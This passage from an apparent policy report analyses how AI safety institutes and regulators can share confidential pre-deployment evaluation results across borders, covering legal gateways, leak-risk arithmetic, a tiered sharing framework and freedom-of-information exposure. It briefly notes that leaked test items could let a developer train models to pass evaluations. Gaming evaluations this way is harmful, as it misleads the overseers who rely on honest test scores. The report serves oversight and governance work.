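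The US agreements are no clearer. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the first ones, signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, as memoranda of understanding covering access to models before and after release. The American institute planned to give the companies feedback together with its British counterpart, so it evidently expected to share something with a close ally. When NIST announced new and renegotiated agreements in May 2026, it mentioned information-sharing and testing in classified environments, but not ownership or publication.

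Stricter rules would apply if any of these agreements were a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a common contract between a US federal laboratory and a company. Under the Stevenson-Wydler Act, the laboratory may not disclose trade secrets obtained from the company. It may also protect the results of the joint work for up to five years if they would have counted as trade secrets or confidential business information had they come from the company. NIST did not say in its 2026 announcement whether the agreements are CRADAs. If they are, the centre could withhold some results until long after they had stopped being relevant.

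Developers also make promises in their safety frameworks, which explain how they will handle dangerous capabilities. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed more than the company's basic level of protection. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind said only that it aimed to inform appropriate authorities, and only if a model had reached a critical level of capability and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. A small state could not count on hearing from either company, because Anthropic's promise covered only the US government and Google DeepMind would decide which authorities were appropriate.

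Such discretion is common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, though the scores cover risk management in general rather than promises to governments, and a young industry can be expected to do badly against the standards of older ones. Some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions such as pausing development, and such wording makes it hard for a regulator to show that a company has broken a promise.

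California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vague. The British government, by contrast, was asked in a parliamentary question in July 2025 how it would make companies honour the commitments behind these frameworks, and replied that it expected them to stand by their agreements, according to Parallel Parliament.

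### The risk of losing access

An institute that depends on voluntary access has to consider how developers will react to each disclosure. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that companies may withhold information from an institute that shares it too widely, unless the law requires them to provide it. She therefore advises the British and American institutes to withhold pre-deployment results from the Network by default until the model is released, and to decide case by case after that. This would protect the institutes' access, but the other members would get the results too late to prepare for the launch.

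Even a small chance of retaliation can make it sensible not to share a result. Suppose a developer gives an institute four models a year to test and would respond to an unwelcome disclosure by excluding the institute for two years. The institute would lose eight evaluations. If sharing one result without consent does half as much good as one evaluation, it is worth doing only if the chance of exclusion is below 1 in 16 (0.5 divided by 8). These numbers are invented, but the calculation helps explain why a holder might refuse to share a result even if it thinks the developer would probably not retaliate.

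Developers can withdraw access. Anthropic reportedly did not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, though that does not mean AISI had shared too much. There is better evidence that fear of losing access changes what evaluators do, because METR admits in the *Frontier Risk Report* that this happened.

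A government could remove much of the threat by making access mandatory. Thurnherr accepts that institutes would need a cooperative relationship less if they could compel companies to share information. In January 2025 the British government confirmed that it intended to introduce binding requirements for the companies developing the most powerful models, according to a written answer (UK Parliament, 2025). In August 2026 testing was still voluntary, and the AI minister had only declined to rule out legislation.

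A legal right to test a model would not guarantee everything that makes a test informative. OpenAI also gave METR the model's raw reasoning and told it about incidents inside the company, and an institute cannot demand documents it doesn't know exist. A law can list some of these things in advance, and the EU's code already covers raw reasoning, past evaluation results and models with the fewest safeguards. However, developers can skip outside evaluation if a model has already proved comparably safe or if they cannot find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts.

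In the invented example, suppose the law guaranteed access to all eight models, but the developer retaliated by withdrawing its voluntary help, which halved the value of each evaluation. The institute would lose the equivalent of four evaluations instead of eight. The threat would be weaker but would still matter, and the institute could accept a 1 in 8 chance of retaliation.

A law requiring access also has to reach the company. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the party to its memorandum with the British government is Google LLC of Mountain View, California. Britain is a large enough market to have some power over an American company, but a small state that demanded access might get the product later or not at all. Mandatory access would do the most good in the US, where most of the leading developers are based.

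Even a full right of access would not help foreign regulators if the institute could not share what it learned. A government that makes access mandatory would also need to authorise its institute to share the results, and to name the kinds of foreign body that may receive them.

### Clauses for a workable agreement

The parties should agree on terms before the test, when nobody knows whether the result will be embarrassing. A law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), helped METR negotiate the agreements for its *Frontier Risk Report*. A small regulator could hardly afford legal help for every model, so a standard agreement would help.

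The agreement should name the permitted recipients, individually or by type, such as the cyber agencies and bank supervisors of listed countries. It should also specify whether their contractors may read the material. A term like "friendly governments" is too vague to reassure a developer, and approving each official separately would take too long in an emergency.

A purpose clause would let the recipient use the result to warn hospitals or supervise banks, for example, but not to help a domestic competitor or negotiate a lower price. Developers will worry most about regulators that can fine them. One compromise would let such a regulator open an inquiry based on the result but require it to gather evidence through its own legal powers.

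The embargo should end when the model is released or on a fixed date, whichever comes first, so that results on models that never launch do not stay confidential indefinitely. It needs an exception for urgent dangers, and training details can stay confidential for longer than the evaluation's findings.

The developer should have a short deadline for requesting redactions, perhaps five working days, and the holder should be free to share the report if it gets no reply by then. METR gave companies a week with its draft, although they had already cleared the non-public facts in it. The developer should be able to remove trade secrets and dangerous details, but not conclusions it dislikes. The recipient should also learn whether the missing passages matter. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) offers a model, because METR read the unredacted report and discussed Anthropic's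 redactions to the public version.

Recipients usually have to get consent from the body that supplied the information before passing it to anyone else, a rule known as originator control. The agreement should give that consent in advance for a short warning to the operators of critical systems. Otherwise a cyber agency could know that hospitals are at risk but have to wait for permission to tell them.

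If the developer and the holder disagree about a passage, an expert they chose beforehand should read the full record and decide within days. In the meantime, the holder should share everything not in dispute, and the developer should continue to provide the access it promised. A clause could at least require the developer to give written reasons for withdrawing, though no clause can make it volunteer its next model.

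## Security risks and how to decide what to share

A developer that shares a result with a dozen foreign agencies risks a leak from any one of them. Each recipient adds officials who could make a mistake and a network that spies could break into. The harm from a leak depends on which part of the record gets out and when.

### What a leak could give away

Even a one-line conclusion can help an attacker. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that some results could spur investment in new weapons programmes or cyberattacks if they became public. It cites the saying that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. Thurnherr notes that a leaked result could also guide competitors or malicious actors to lines of research they would not have considered.

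The bomb comparison applies best to surprising results. Hacking groups can already learn from developers' announcements that AI models can find software flaws. They would learn much more from a leaked result showing that a model had solved a laboratory problem that specialists thought was out of reach.

The same result could show a rival developer that it is falling behind, since dangerous abilities tend to rise with general ability. The rival might then cut back on safety work to catch up. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* suggests that developers could tell each other only that a model has passed a dangerous threshold, set the thresholds high so that the notice reveals little else, and withhold the details until launch. An institute could send foreign agencies the same kind of notice.

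Details of an unpatched flaw do the most immediate harm, because an attacker can use them the same day. Elicitation methods take more work to exploit, but they may also draw dangerous abilities out of similar models. Methods that took creativity, expert knowledge or long experiments to develop are the most worth protecting, since a leak would save an attacker that effort.

Leaked test items may do no harm until they get into training data. The evaluator then has to replace them, but if it doesn't know about the leak, it will keep reporting misleading scores. A developer could also train on the items deliberately to pass the test, and someone could use items about dangerous tasks to make a model better at those tasks. Evaluators can limit the damage by never sharing some of their items.

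Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities can involve information that matters to national security regardless of AI. They also warn that cooperation could help a rival state catch up. Their paper is about rivals such as the US and China, so the warning applies to a friendly small state mainly if a rival could get the shared results from it.

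Evaluation results are still much less dangerous than the model itself. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts and rated the risks of giving outside evaluators different kinds of access. For evaluation data and results, they rated the risk of accidental exposure as high, the risks of someone using the material to rebuild a model's abilities or bypass its safeguards as medium, and the risk of direct use in an attack as low. Overall, access to evaluation data and results was one of the two least risky kinds. Google supported the project, and the ratings are rough judgements about private evaluators, not governments. Even so, the danger of losing a model's weights is not a good reason for a developer to withhold a table of scores.

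### Leaks so far

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a government or regulator leaking a confidential AI evaluation. The nearest case is a developer accidentally exposing its own files. On 26 March 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) revealed that Anthropic had left a draft blog post about Claude Mythos and nearly 3,000 other unpublished files in a public data store. Anthropic's publishing software made uploads public unless the user changed a setting.

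The draft described the model as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". This was the company's summary rather than a test record, so readers learned that the model had these capabilities but not how to elicit them. Anthropic announced the model 12 days later anyway.

Meta's LLaMA is a better example of the risk from recipients, although it involved a model rather than evaluation results. Meta gave LLaMA to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, leaked onto the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues attribute the leak to human and technical errors and inadequate protection. Far fewer people would want an evaluation record than wanted to run LLaMA, but they could include intelligence services.

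The lack of known leaks is weak evidence that sharing is safe. Few governments have received such records, and a spy who obtains one has no reason to announce it. Even if nothing had leaked, it would take about 300 transfers to be 95% confident that the risk of a leak was below 1% per transfer, assuming every transfer carried the same independent risk.

### Two questions and three tiers

In 2025, Thurnherr proposed a framework for deciding what the British and American institutes should share with the Network. It starts from information that would be useful to share because it builds agreement on standards, trust between institutes or their capacity to do research. The institute then asks two questions:

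- Does the information include anything sensitive or proprietary?
- Could a leak advance research into AI capabilities or increase risks to national security?

The answer to each can be no, unclear or yes, and the two answers together determine the tier.

| Tier | Answers | Kinds of information |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers": share by default | No to both | Lessons from running an institute, and its strategy; evaluation standards; risk management standards; evaluation software and other infrastructure; definitions of an AI incident |
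| "Gray area": decide case by case | At least one unclear, neither yes | Pre-deployment results shared after deployment; results of post-deployment tests; detailed evaluation methods; preliminary research on safety and evaluation; risk estimates and capability forecasts |
| "High trust": withhold from the Network by default | Yes to at least one | Pre-deployment results shared before deployment; access to unreleased models; proprietary information such as weights and training data; reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

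The institute may still share information from the top, high-trust tier with a trusted ally. Thurnherr also thinks that less detailed reports of cyber incidents could go to the Network. The full reports might reveal weaknesses that help someone steal a model.

Pre-deployment results move from the top tier to the middle one once the model launches, even if their content hasn't changed. A leak before launch could help a rival company or state catch up. After launch, a leak would harm the developer less, but the developer may still resent an institute that shares detailed results without asking.

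### Where the framework falls short

The framework ranks information by what the British and American institutes would gain or lose from sharing it. If a foreign hospital secures its network before a launch, the benefit counts only indirectly, for example by building trust in the institute that warned it. The hospital's government would probably consider pre-launch results some of the most useful information it could receive, but the framework puts them in the most restricted tier. This is a fair choice for a paper about two institutes' interests, but it makes the framework a poor guide to what other states need.

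Those interests may also favour more sharing than the framework suggests. Bucknall and colleagues note that in the early 1960s the US gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. A short warning about a model's hacking ability could similarly avoid revealing secrets while serving both countries' interests, since an attack on a foreign bank can spread to banks at home.

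The question about leaks doesn't specify how likely or serious the harm must be to count as a yes. Thurnherr warns that detailed evaluation methods could help malicious actors elicit dangerous abilities, which seems to imply a yes, but she puts these methods in the gray area. An institute therefore has to judge the likelihood and severity of the harm for itself. If it answers yes to either question, the default is to withhold the information from the Network, however large the benefit.

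The categories are also broad, as Thurnherr acknowledges. "Pre-deployment results" covers every layer of the record. For example, AISI's conclusion that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks contained nothing about how Anthropic had built the model and would have given an attacker little help. An institute that asked the two questions about this conclusion alone could reasonably answer "unclear" to both, which would put the conclusion in the gray area even before launch. The institute could keep the transcripts of the attacks in the top tier and still share part of the record with a small state before launch.

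The framework also assumes that institutes depend on developers' goodwill. This was realistic in 2025 and still is for AISI, but may not stay true everywhere. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes an executive order as reinforcing a state's claim to see and assess a model before anyone else. Such a claim could make a government less dependent on goodwill, but would not make a leak less harmful. A government that sees models first might also guard its results more closely.

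The institute can avoid losing a developer's goodwill by asking permission to share results, a step the framework leaves out. Google DeepMind's safety framework, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, allows for such a request because it says the company may consider disclosing information to outside organisations as well as governments. Once the developer consents, the institute can focus on the consequences of a leak.

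Thurnherr names three other drawbacks of sharing but leaves them out of the framework. Sharing takes staff time, can lock an institute into a strategy it has already announced, and can lead every institute to use the same methods. Using the same methods would be bad for recipients, because a second institute's test is a much weaker check if it has the same blind spots as the first.

### How the risk grows with the number of recipients

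Thurnherr notes that sharing with more actors makes a leak more likely, but her two questions do not take their number into account. A simple model can. Suppose that each of n recipients has the same probability p of leaking a result, and that the leaks are independent. The probability that nobody leaks is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

One more recipient raises this chance by p(1 − p)^n, because it changes the outcome only if it leaks and none of the other n do. The table uses a p of 1% purely for illustration.

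| Recipients | Chance of at least one leak | Added by the next recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.99 percentage points |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.90 percentage points |
| 40 | 33.1% | 0.67 percentage points |
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.37 percentage points |

Nobody seems to have measured p for AI evaluations. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used a similar model to study how long large groups can keep a secret. He used three exposed scandals, including the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance of internet users, to estimate that each person who knew a secret had a chance of between 4 and 245 in a million of exposing it each year. At those rates, an agency where 40 people had read a result would have between about a 0.02% and a 1% chance of leaking it within a year.

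Both figures could be far off for evaluation results. Grimes deliberately overestimated how many people knew each secret, which lowers the estimates, and he did not count hacking. But he used only secrets that came out, which raises the estimates. The calculation still shows that an agency can reduce its risk by letting fewer of its own staff read the record.

Because the figures in the last column of the table fall, sharing with many recipients can be worthwhile even when sharing with a few is not. Suppose a leak would do 100 units of harm and each recipient gains 0.9 units from the result. Ten recipients gain 9 units in total, but the expected harm is 9.6, so sharing with them is a mistake. Forty recipients gain 36 units against an expected harm of 33.1, so sharing with all of them is worthwhile. If the recipients are identical, the best choice is always to share with all of them or none.

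Real recipients differ in how much they need the result. Suppose the ten that need it most gain 3 units each and the other thirty gain only 0.3 each. Sharing with the ten produces a net gain of 20.4 units (30 minus 9.6), while sharing with all forty produces only 5.9 (39 minus 33.1), so the smaller group is the better choice. This case is probably more realistic for technical details, which only a few agencies can use. A plain warning is useful to almost everyone and would do little harm if it leaked, so the holder can send it widely.

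The total risk of a leak keeps rising as the holder adds recipients, so the falling figures do not justify adding more. At 69 recipients, a leak becomes more likely than not. A holder with that many recipients should send them only what it would be willing to publish and share anything more dangerous with a smaller group.

The model also leaves out any extra harm from a second leak. The second leak may do more damage than the first, for example if one recipient leaks a file to a rival company and another then puts it online. If each leak did separate harm, every new recipient would add the full 1%, however many there already were.

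### Unequal and linked recipients

One insecure recipient can add more risk of a leak than all the others together. Suppose that nine agencies each have a 0.5% chance of leaking and a tenth has a 10% chance. The chance of at least one leak is 14.0%, compared with 4.4% without the tenth agency. The holder could send the tenth agency only the conclusion, or have its officials read the rest under tighter controls. Excluding it could be a mistake, because an agency that cannot protect a document probably cannot protect a tax portal well either, and may need the warning most.

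Leaks at different agencies may be linked. If ten agencies store the result on the same file-sharing service, one break-in can expose every copy. In the extreme case, each agency has a 1% chance of leaking, but either all ten leak or none do. The chance of at least one leak is then 1%, instead of the 9.6% it would be if the leaks were independent.

In practice, a shared service is likely to add another risk. If there is a 5% chance that someone breaks into it, on top of each agency's independent 1% risk, the total risk for ten agencies is 14.1%. With only one agency, it would still be about 6%. Sharing with fewer agencies therefore cannot bring the risk below 5%, and to get below that the holder has to make the service safer or stop using it.

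The developer holding a result can leak it too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool Claude Code days after the Mythos draft came to light. Two incidents are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the idea that leaks cluster in organisations with careless habits. A developer that refuses to share a result because foreign agencies might leak it should compare those agencies' security with its own.

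### How long the result stays sensitive

The conclusion of a test can quickly stop being sensitive. Mythos Preview's hacking ability was secret until late March 2026 but public knowledge in April, so attackers would have learned almost nothing from a leak in May. By then, GPT-5.5 had also equalled Mythos Preview's April score on AISI's simulated company network.

Other parts of the record stay sensitive for longer. A software flaw remains dangerous after a patch is released, until users install it. Test items stay sensitive for as long as the evaluator uses the test. An elicitation method may become more dangerous with time. If it works only on a closed model, the developer can watch for misuse and block accounts, but once an open-weight model has similar abilities, an attacker can use the method in private. Some details of biological or chemical weapons may never be safe to release. A single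 embargo date for the whole record would therefore either withhold the conclusion for too long or release the methods too early.

In the leak model, shortening the sensitive period reduces the risk as much as cutting the number of recipients by the same proportion. Suppose each recipient's 1% chance of a leak is spread evenly over a year, but the result is sensitive for only three months. With 40 recipients, the chance of a harmful leak is then 9.6%, the same as for 10 recipients over the whole year.

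The holder can also wait until sharing the results would do less harm, but delay makes sense only if the benefit of sharing falls more slowly than the harm. This is true for long-term planning. For example, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, combines two years of test results into public trends, which remain useful to a ministry even though many of the models are old. But a warning loses much of its value once attackers have the model.

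A compromise is to share in stages. Suppose five cyber agencies receive the full result two months before launch and another 35 receive it at launch. When the number of recipients changes, the holder has to add up the risk period by period. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) amends the author's own earlier formula on this point. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the result per year, the chance of a leak before launch is 0.8%, compared with 6.5% if all 40 had received it at the start. The 35 would lose two months of preparation, so the holder should at least send them the conclusion and some defensive advice when it briefs the five.

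## Laws that permit or block passing results on

Every transfer of an evaluation result to a foreign body, such as a cyber agency, must pass two legal tests. First, the sender needs a legal gateway, a provision that permits an authority to disclose otherwise confidential information to a named kind of recipient. Second, the recipient must be able to keep the material confidential under its own law, even when a journalist, a court or a member of parliament asks for it. A developer's consent can often replace the gateway, but the second test still applies.

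The EU's AI Act has rules on both, which makes it the fullest example so far.

### From the developer to the AI Office

Developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task (like the models behind ChatGPT), must keep technical documentation that includes evaluation results. If a model poses "systemic risk", which mostly means it is among the most advanced, its developer must also test it for weaknesses and misuse, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show that they comply.

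A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter must give the AI Office a model report by the time it puts the model on the EU market. The report describes the model, explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable, and includes evaluation results and any available reports by outside evaluators. It must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so the AI Office sees parts of the transcripts as well as scores. The developer may redact the report only where national security law requires it. For its most capable models, the developer must send an update at least every six months.

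The public gets at most a summary of the report. National authorities don't automatically get a copy, and the AI Office may not have one until launch day.

The AI Office can also demand further documents or test a model itself. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that in May 2026 the Office still depended on developers to volunteer access. It has had stronger powers since August, detailed in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission may require access to a model's weights and source code, and may make the developer switch off logging so the company cannot watch the tests. Results from such a test would be easier to share because the Commission would not need to sign a developer's NDA to get them, but the Act's confidentiality rules would still apply.

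### The first information requests

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and it used them that month to send its first requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent them that week, so the date of 29 August in Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* is probably a mistake.

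Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) puts the total for all the requests at more than 30, so far fewer companies may have received safety questions.

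It is not entirely clear how binding the requests were. Mondaq calls them legally binding, but according to Mätzler they were titled "Simple request for information". A company doesn't have to answer a simple request from the AI Office about an AI system (a product such as a chatbot, as opposed to the model inside it). The Act has no such exception for models, and under Article 91 the developer "shall supply" what the Commission asks for. Euractiv reports that if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company for not replying. The companies therefore seem to have had a duty to answer from the start, but to have risked a fine for silence only after a second request. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

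The Commission did not name the companies. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post relaying a Euronews report, later identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. It also reported that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the hacking incidents behind the requests. In October the Commission was still reviewing replies. The answers on outside evaluators would help a bank supervisor judge how independent a published test was, but there is no public sign that the Commission has passed any replies to a national authority.

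### What a small member state can obtain

Only the European Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities, which check products on their own markets, supervise many of the AI systems that companies build with those models. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended Act, shows several ways these authorities can get information.

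| Situation | What the national authority receives | How firm the right is |
|---|---|---|
| It is investigating a high-risk system but cannot get information about the underlying model | Information about the model within 30 days | Firm, but the AI Office decides what is relevant |
| It suspects that a system under the AI Office's supervision breaks the rules | A reply within four months, then news of major developments if the AI Office acts | Firm, but excludes anything confidential |
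| It wants the Commission to use its powers over a model | Possibly an investigation, with no promise of the results | Discretionary |
| A developer reports a serious incident involving a model | The report, "as appropriate" | Weak |
| Another member state finds that a system breaks the rules beyond its own borders | The results of that state's evaluation | Firm |

Suppose Malta's financial supervisor is investigating a bank's credit-scoring system, which a software firm built on an American model. If the supervisor has tried every other way to get information about the model, it can ask the AI Office. It might receive evidence that the model treats some groups of applicants unfairly. It probably would not receive results on the model's ability to hack other networks, since these have little bearing on whether the credit-scoring system is lawful.

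Malta's cyber agency could not make this request unless it is also a market surveillance authority, even though it is the body that most needs the hacking results. By contrast, the Act lets bodies that protect fundamental rights request documents on high-risk systems from the market surveillance authority when they need them for their work.

Even the supervisor's right will be of little use for a while, because the main requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements to these dates. It also gave the AI Office sole charge of most systems whose developer made the underlying model. National authorities gained the right to a reply within four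 months, but lost most of their power to investigate such systems themselves.

The AI Office must consult the AI Board, which has a representative from every member state, before it evaluates a model. A small state should therefore learn of a test in advance, but the Act does not entitle it to the result. If the state obtains technical material, it can hire experts from the Commission's scientific panel to help interpret it, and under the Omnibus the fees should match what the Commission pays.

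Staffing may matter as much as the law. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 people work on AI safety. They would have to supervise the developers while answering requests from 27 states. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

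### Article 78 and countries outside the EU

The Omnibus left the Act's main confidentiality rule, Article 78, unchanged. The Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act must protect trade secrets, investigations and national security. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, must secure it against hackers, and must delete it when they no longer need it for its original purpose. The deletion rule could make it harder for a small state to compare this year's model with last year's.

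An analysis on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 of the EU AI Act favours secrecy over regulators' access. It quotes the article as providing that protection "must not prevent or hinder effective enforcement", but the adopted text does not contain those words. Effective implementation of the Act is only one of the interests that confidentiality is meant to protect, which helps regulators less than the quotation suggests. However, the article does not affect authorities' existing rights to exchange information and issue warnings. Article 78 would therefore not prevent the AI Office from warning national authorities about a dangerous model, provided the warning left out trade secrets.

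The article also contains a weak form of originator control. Before disclosing certain information, an authority must consult the national authority that supplied it, but does not need its consent. The rule covers only some high-risk systems that police, border, immigration or asylum authorities use, and only when disclosure would endanger security. A foreign institute that sends the Commission a report on a general-purpose model would need a separate agreement to have a veto over onward sharing.

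Paragraph 5 allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries", meaning countries outside the EU, if they have already concluded an arrangement with them that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The exchange must also be necessary and comply with international and trade agreements. Because the paragraph uses the word "may", a foreign regulator is not entitled to the information even when these conditions are met.

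The word "regulatory" could exclude the bodies best able to understand the material. AISI and the US centre have no regulatory powers, so they probably do not qualify. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, presumably does. A small state outside the EU might do best to apply through its bank supervisor, which is clearly a regulator, though it may have no staff who can read a transcript.

There appears to be no published arrangement under this paragraph, and no documented exchange of a general-purpose model's evaluation results, either with a foreign regulator or within the EU. The rules on enforcing the Act against these models have applied only since August 2026, and an exchange could happen unannounced. A state that wants to use this provision should still negotiate its arrangement now, because there would be no time to do so in an emergency.

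### The United States

The US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets unless the law authorises it. Offenders can go to prison for up to a year, and they lose their jobs. An employee of the American testing centre would therefore want either the developer's consent or clear legal authority before emailing its technical details to a foreign regulator. No federal law seems to specifically authorise sending AI evaluation results to foreign regulators. US export controls could also restrict sharing some technical material.

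Anyone can request records from a US federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act. One exemption covers confidential commercial information that the agency obtained from someone else. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and supplies it under an assurance of privacy. The exemption should protect a developer's training details, but it fits the centre's own scores less well because its staff produced them.

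To withhold its own findings, the centre would need another exemption, such as those for classified information or certain internal deliberations. It would have a stronger defence if it had a cooperative research and development agreement with the developer, because the Stevenson-Wydler Act's five-year protection also applies to these requests.

Classification protects a result from public records requests but makes it harder to send abroad. A foreign recipient generally needs a security agreement with the US, cleared staff and approved storage. Close allies have these for military purposes, but a small country's bank supervisor probably does not. An institute that wants to help such recipients should write an unclassified version of the conclusion at the same time as the classified report.

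### The United Kingdom

AISI has no statute of its own, but its parent department can generally share information without a specific statutory power (a "gateway"), which a regulator would need. AISI must still honour its contracts and the common-law duty of confidence, so in practice most cases depend on whether the developer consents.

Regulators work under stricter rules. Suppose AISI gives the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises financial firms, a confidential result about an OpenAI model to help with the authority's work. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the authority would normally need consent from both AISI and OpenAI to disclose the result further, unless a statutory gateway permitted the disclosure. An official who broke this rule could face up to two years in prison. The result would be safer with the regulator than with AISI but harder to pass on, so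 AISI should work out who else may need it before sharing it.

The department that houses AISI must answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. The Act's exemption for information received in confidence covers only what AISI obtained from others, much like the American exemption for commercial information. To withhold its own findings, AISI would have to rely on other exemptions, such as those for commercial harm or national security, and weigh the public interest in disclosure.

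### Whether the recipient can keep a secret

Another country's law may not protect the same things as the holder's own. In Sweden, for example, people have a constitutional right to see official documents, including those an authority receives from abroad, and the authority can refuse only if a provision of the secrecy law applies. Swedish law protects foreign relations, so the authority may well be able to refuse, but a foreign institute would want to know which provision applies before it sends anything. Medicines regulators often deal with such doubts through signed confidentiality commitments.

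Parliaments and courts are harder to refuse than journalists. A committee investigating why a tax portal failed could ask what the cyber agency knew beforehand. A company fighting a ban will demand the evidence, and a court may find it unfair for the regulator to rely on a report the company cannot respond to.

In EU proceedings where the Commission may fine the developer of a general-purpose model, a few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the full file, but may not show it to the developer that hired them. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold or redact a document even from these advisers. This protects an evaluator's test items better than open disclosure would. But under the implementing regulation, anyone who voluntarily supplies a document for these proceedings agrees that the developer's outside advisers may get access to it. An institute should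 therefore ask whether its report alone would be enough before it sends the Commission its private test questions.

Staff who change jobs are another risk, because an official who has read a rival's results is valuable to an AI company. The implementing regulation covers outside advisers who go to work for the developer under investigation, or another company in the same market, within three years of the investigation's end. They and the developer must promptly tell the Commission, and the advisers must give assurances that they no longer have the documents and will keep the contents secret. The rule does not ban the move, and the advisers may still remember what they read. A small state with only three or four AI specialists may have nobody to replace an official who leaves, and could find a long ban on industry jobs hard to impose.

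Penalties may also be too weak to reassure a developer. A year in prison may deter an official, but it doesn't compensate the developer. A contract could provide for damages, but state immunity often makes it difficult to sue a foreign government. The EU treaties make the Union liable for damage that its institutions cause, so a developer could sue the Commission, but it would be harder to prove how much a leaked score had cost the developer.

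### A request for a foreign institute's report

A hypothetical case shows how British law would treat a request for a confidential report. A month before a new American model launches, the US testing centre sends Ofcom a confidential report on it, with a one-page conclusion, some details that the developer supplied, and ten private test items. A journalist hears about the report and asks Ofcom for a copy.

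Ofcom has to consider the request even though the report was written abroad, because the Freedom of Information Act covers information that a public authority holds, wherever it came from. Ofcom normally has 20 working days to reply. It may be able to refuse to confirm or deny that it has the report if confirming this would reveal something sensitive, such as the model's existence.

If the American centre gave Ofcom a report in confidence, Ofcom could withhold it under the exemption for confidential information from another state, which covers organs of foreign governments. Ofcom would not have to prove that disclosure would cause harm, but it would have to release the report if the public interest favoured disclosure. The exemption would not cover a report that came directly from a private evaluator such as METR.

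The exemption for information received in confidence may be more reliable. It can cover the centre's findings as well as the developer's details, because Ofcom received the whole report from someone else. AISI could not use the exemption for its own findings, so the recipient of a report can have stronger grounds for withholding it than the author. Ofcom would have to show that the centre or the developer could successfully sue over the disclosure, and such a claim would fail if the public interest justified releasing the material.

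The journalist could argue that people have a right to know whether Ofcom ignored a warning. This is a strong argument for releasing the conclusion, especially if something has already gone wrong, but not for releasing the test items. Ofcom should consult the centre, which will probably object but cannot veto the release, because originator control is a promise between authorities and does not override the Act.

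Before launch, Ofcom would probably be right to withhold the whole report. If the developer then publishes similar findings with the model, those in the report are no longer confidential, and a new request for its conclusion could succeed. The journalist can ask for an internal review, complain to the Information Commissioner and appeal to a tribunal, so Ofcom may still be defending its refusal long after the launch. The American centre could help Ofcom do so by marking which passages came from the developer, which contain test material, and when each stops being confidential.

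The centre could also let Ofcom's staff read the report on its own system without giving them a copy. Ofcom might then hold nothing for the journalist to request except the notes its staff took.

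## Methods of controlling access to shared results

A holder can limit what a recipient sees, when, and what the recipient can do with the information afterwards. No single method does all three well, so a holder will often need to combine several.

### Redacted summaries

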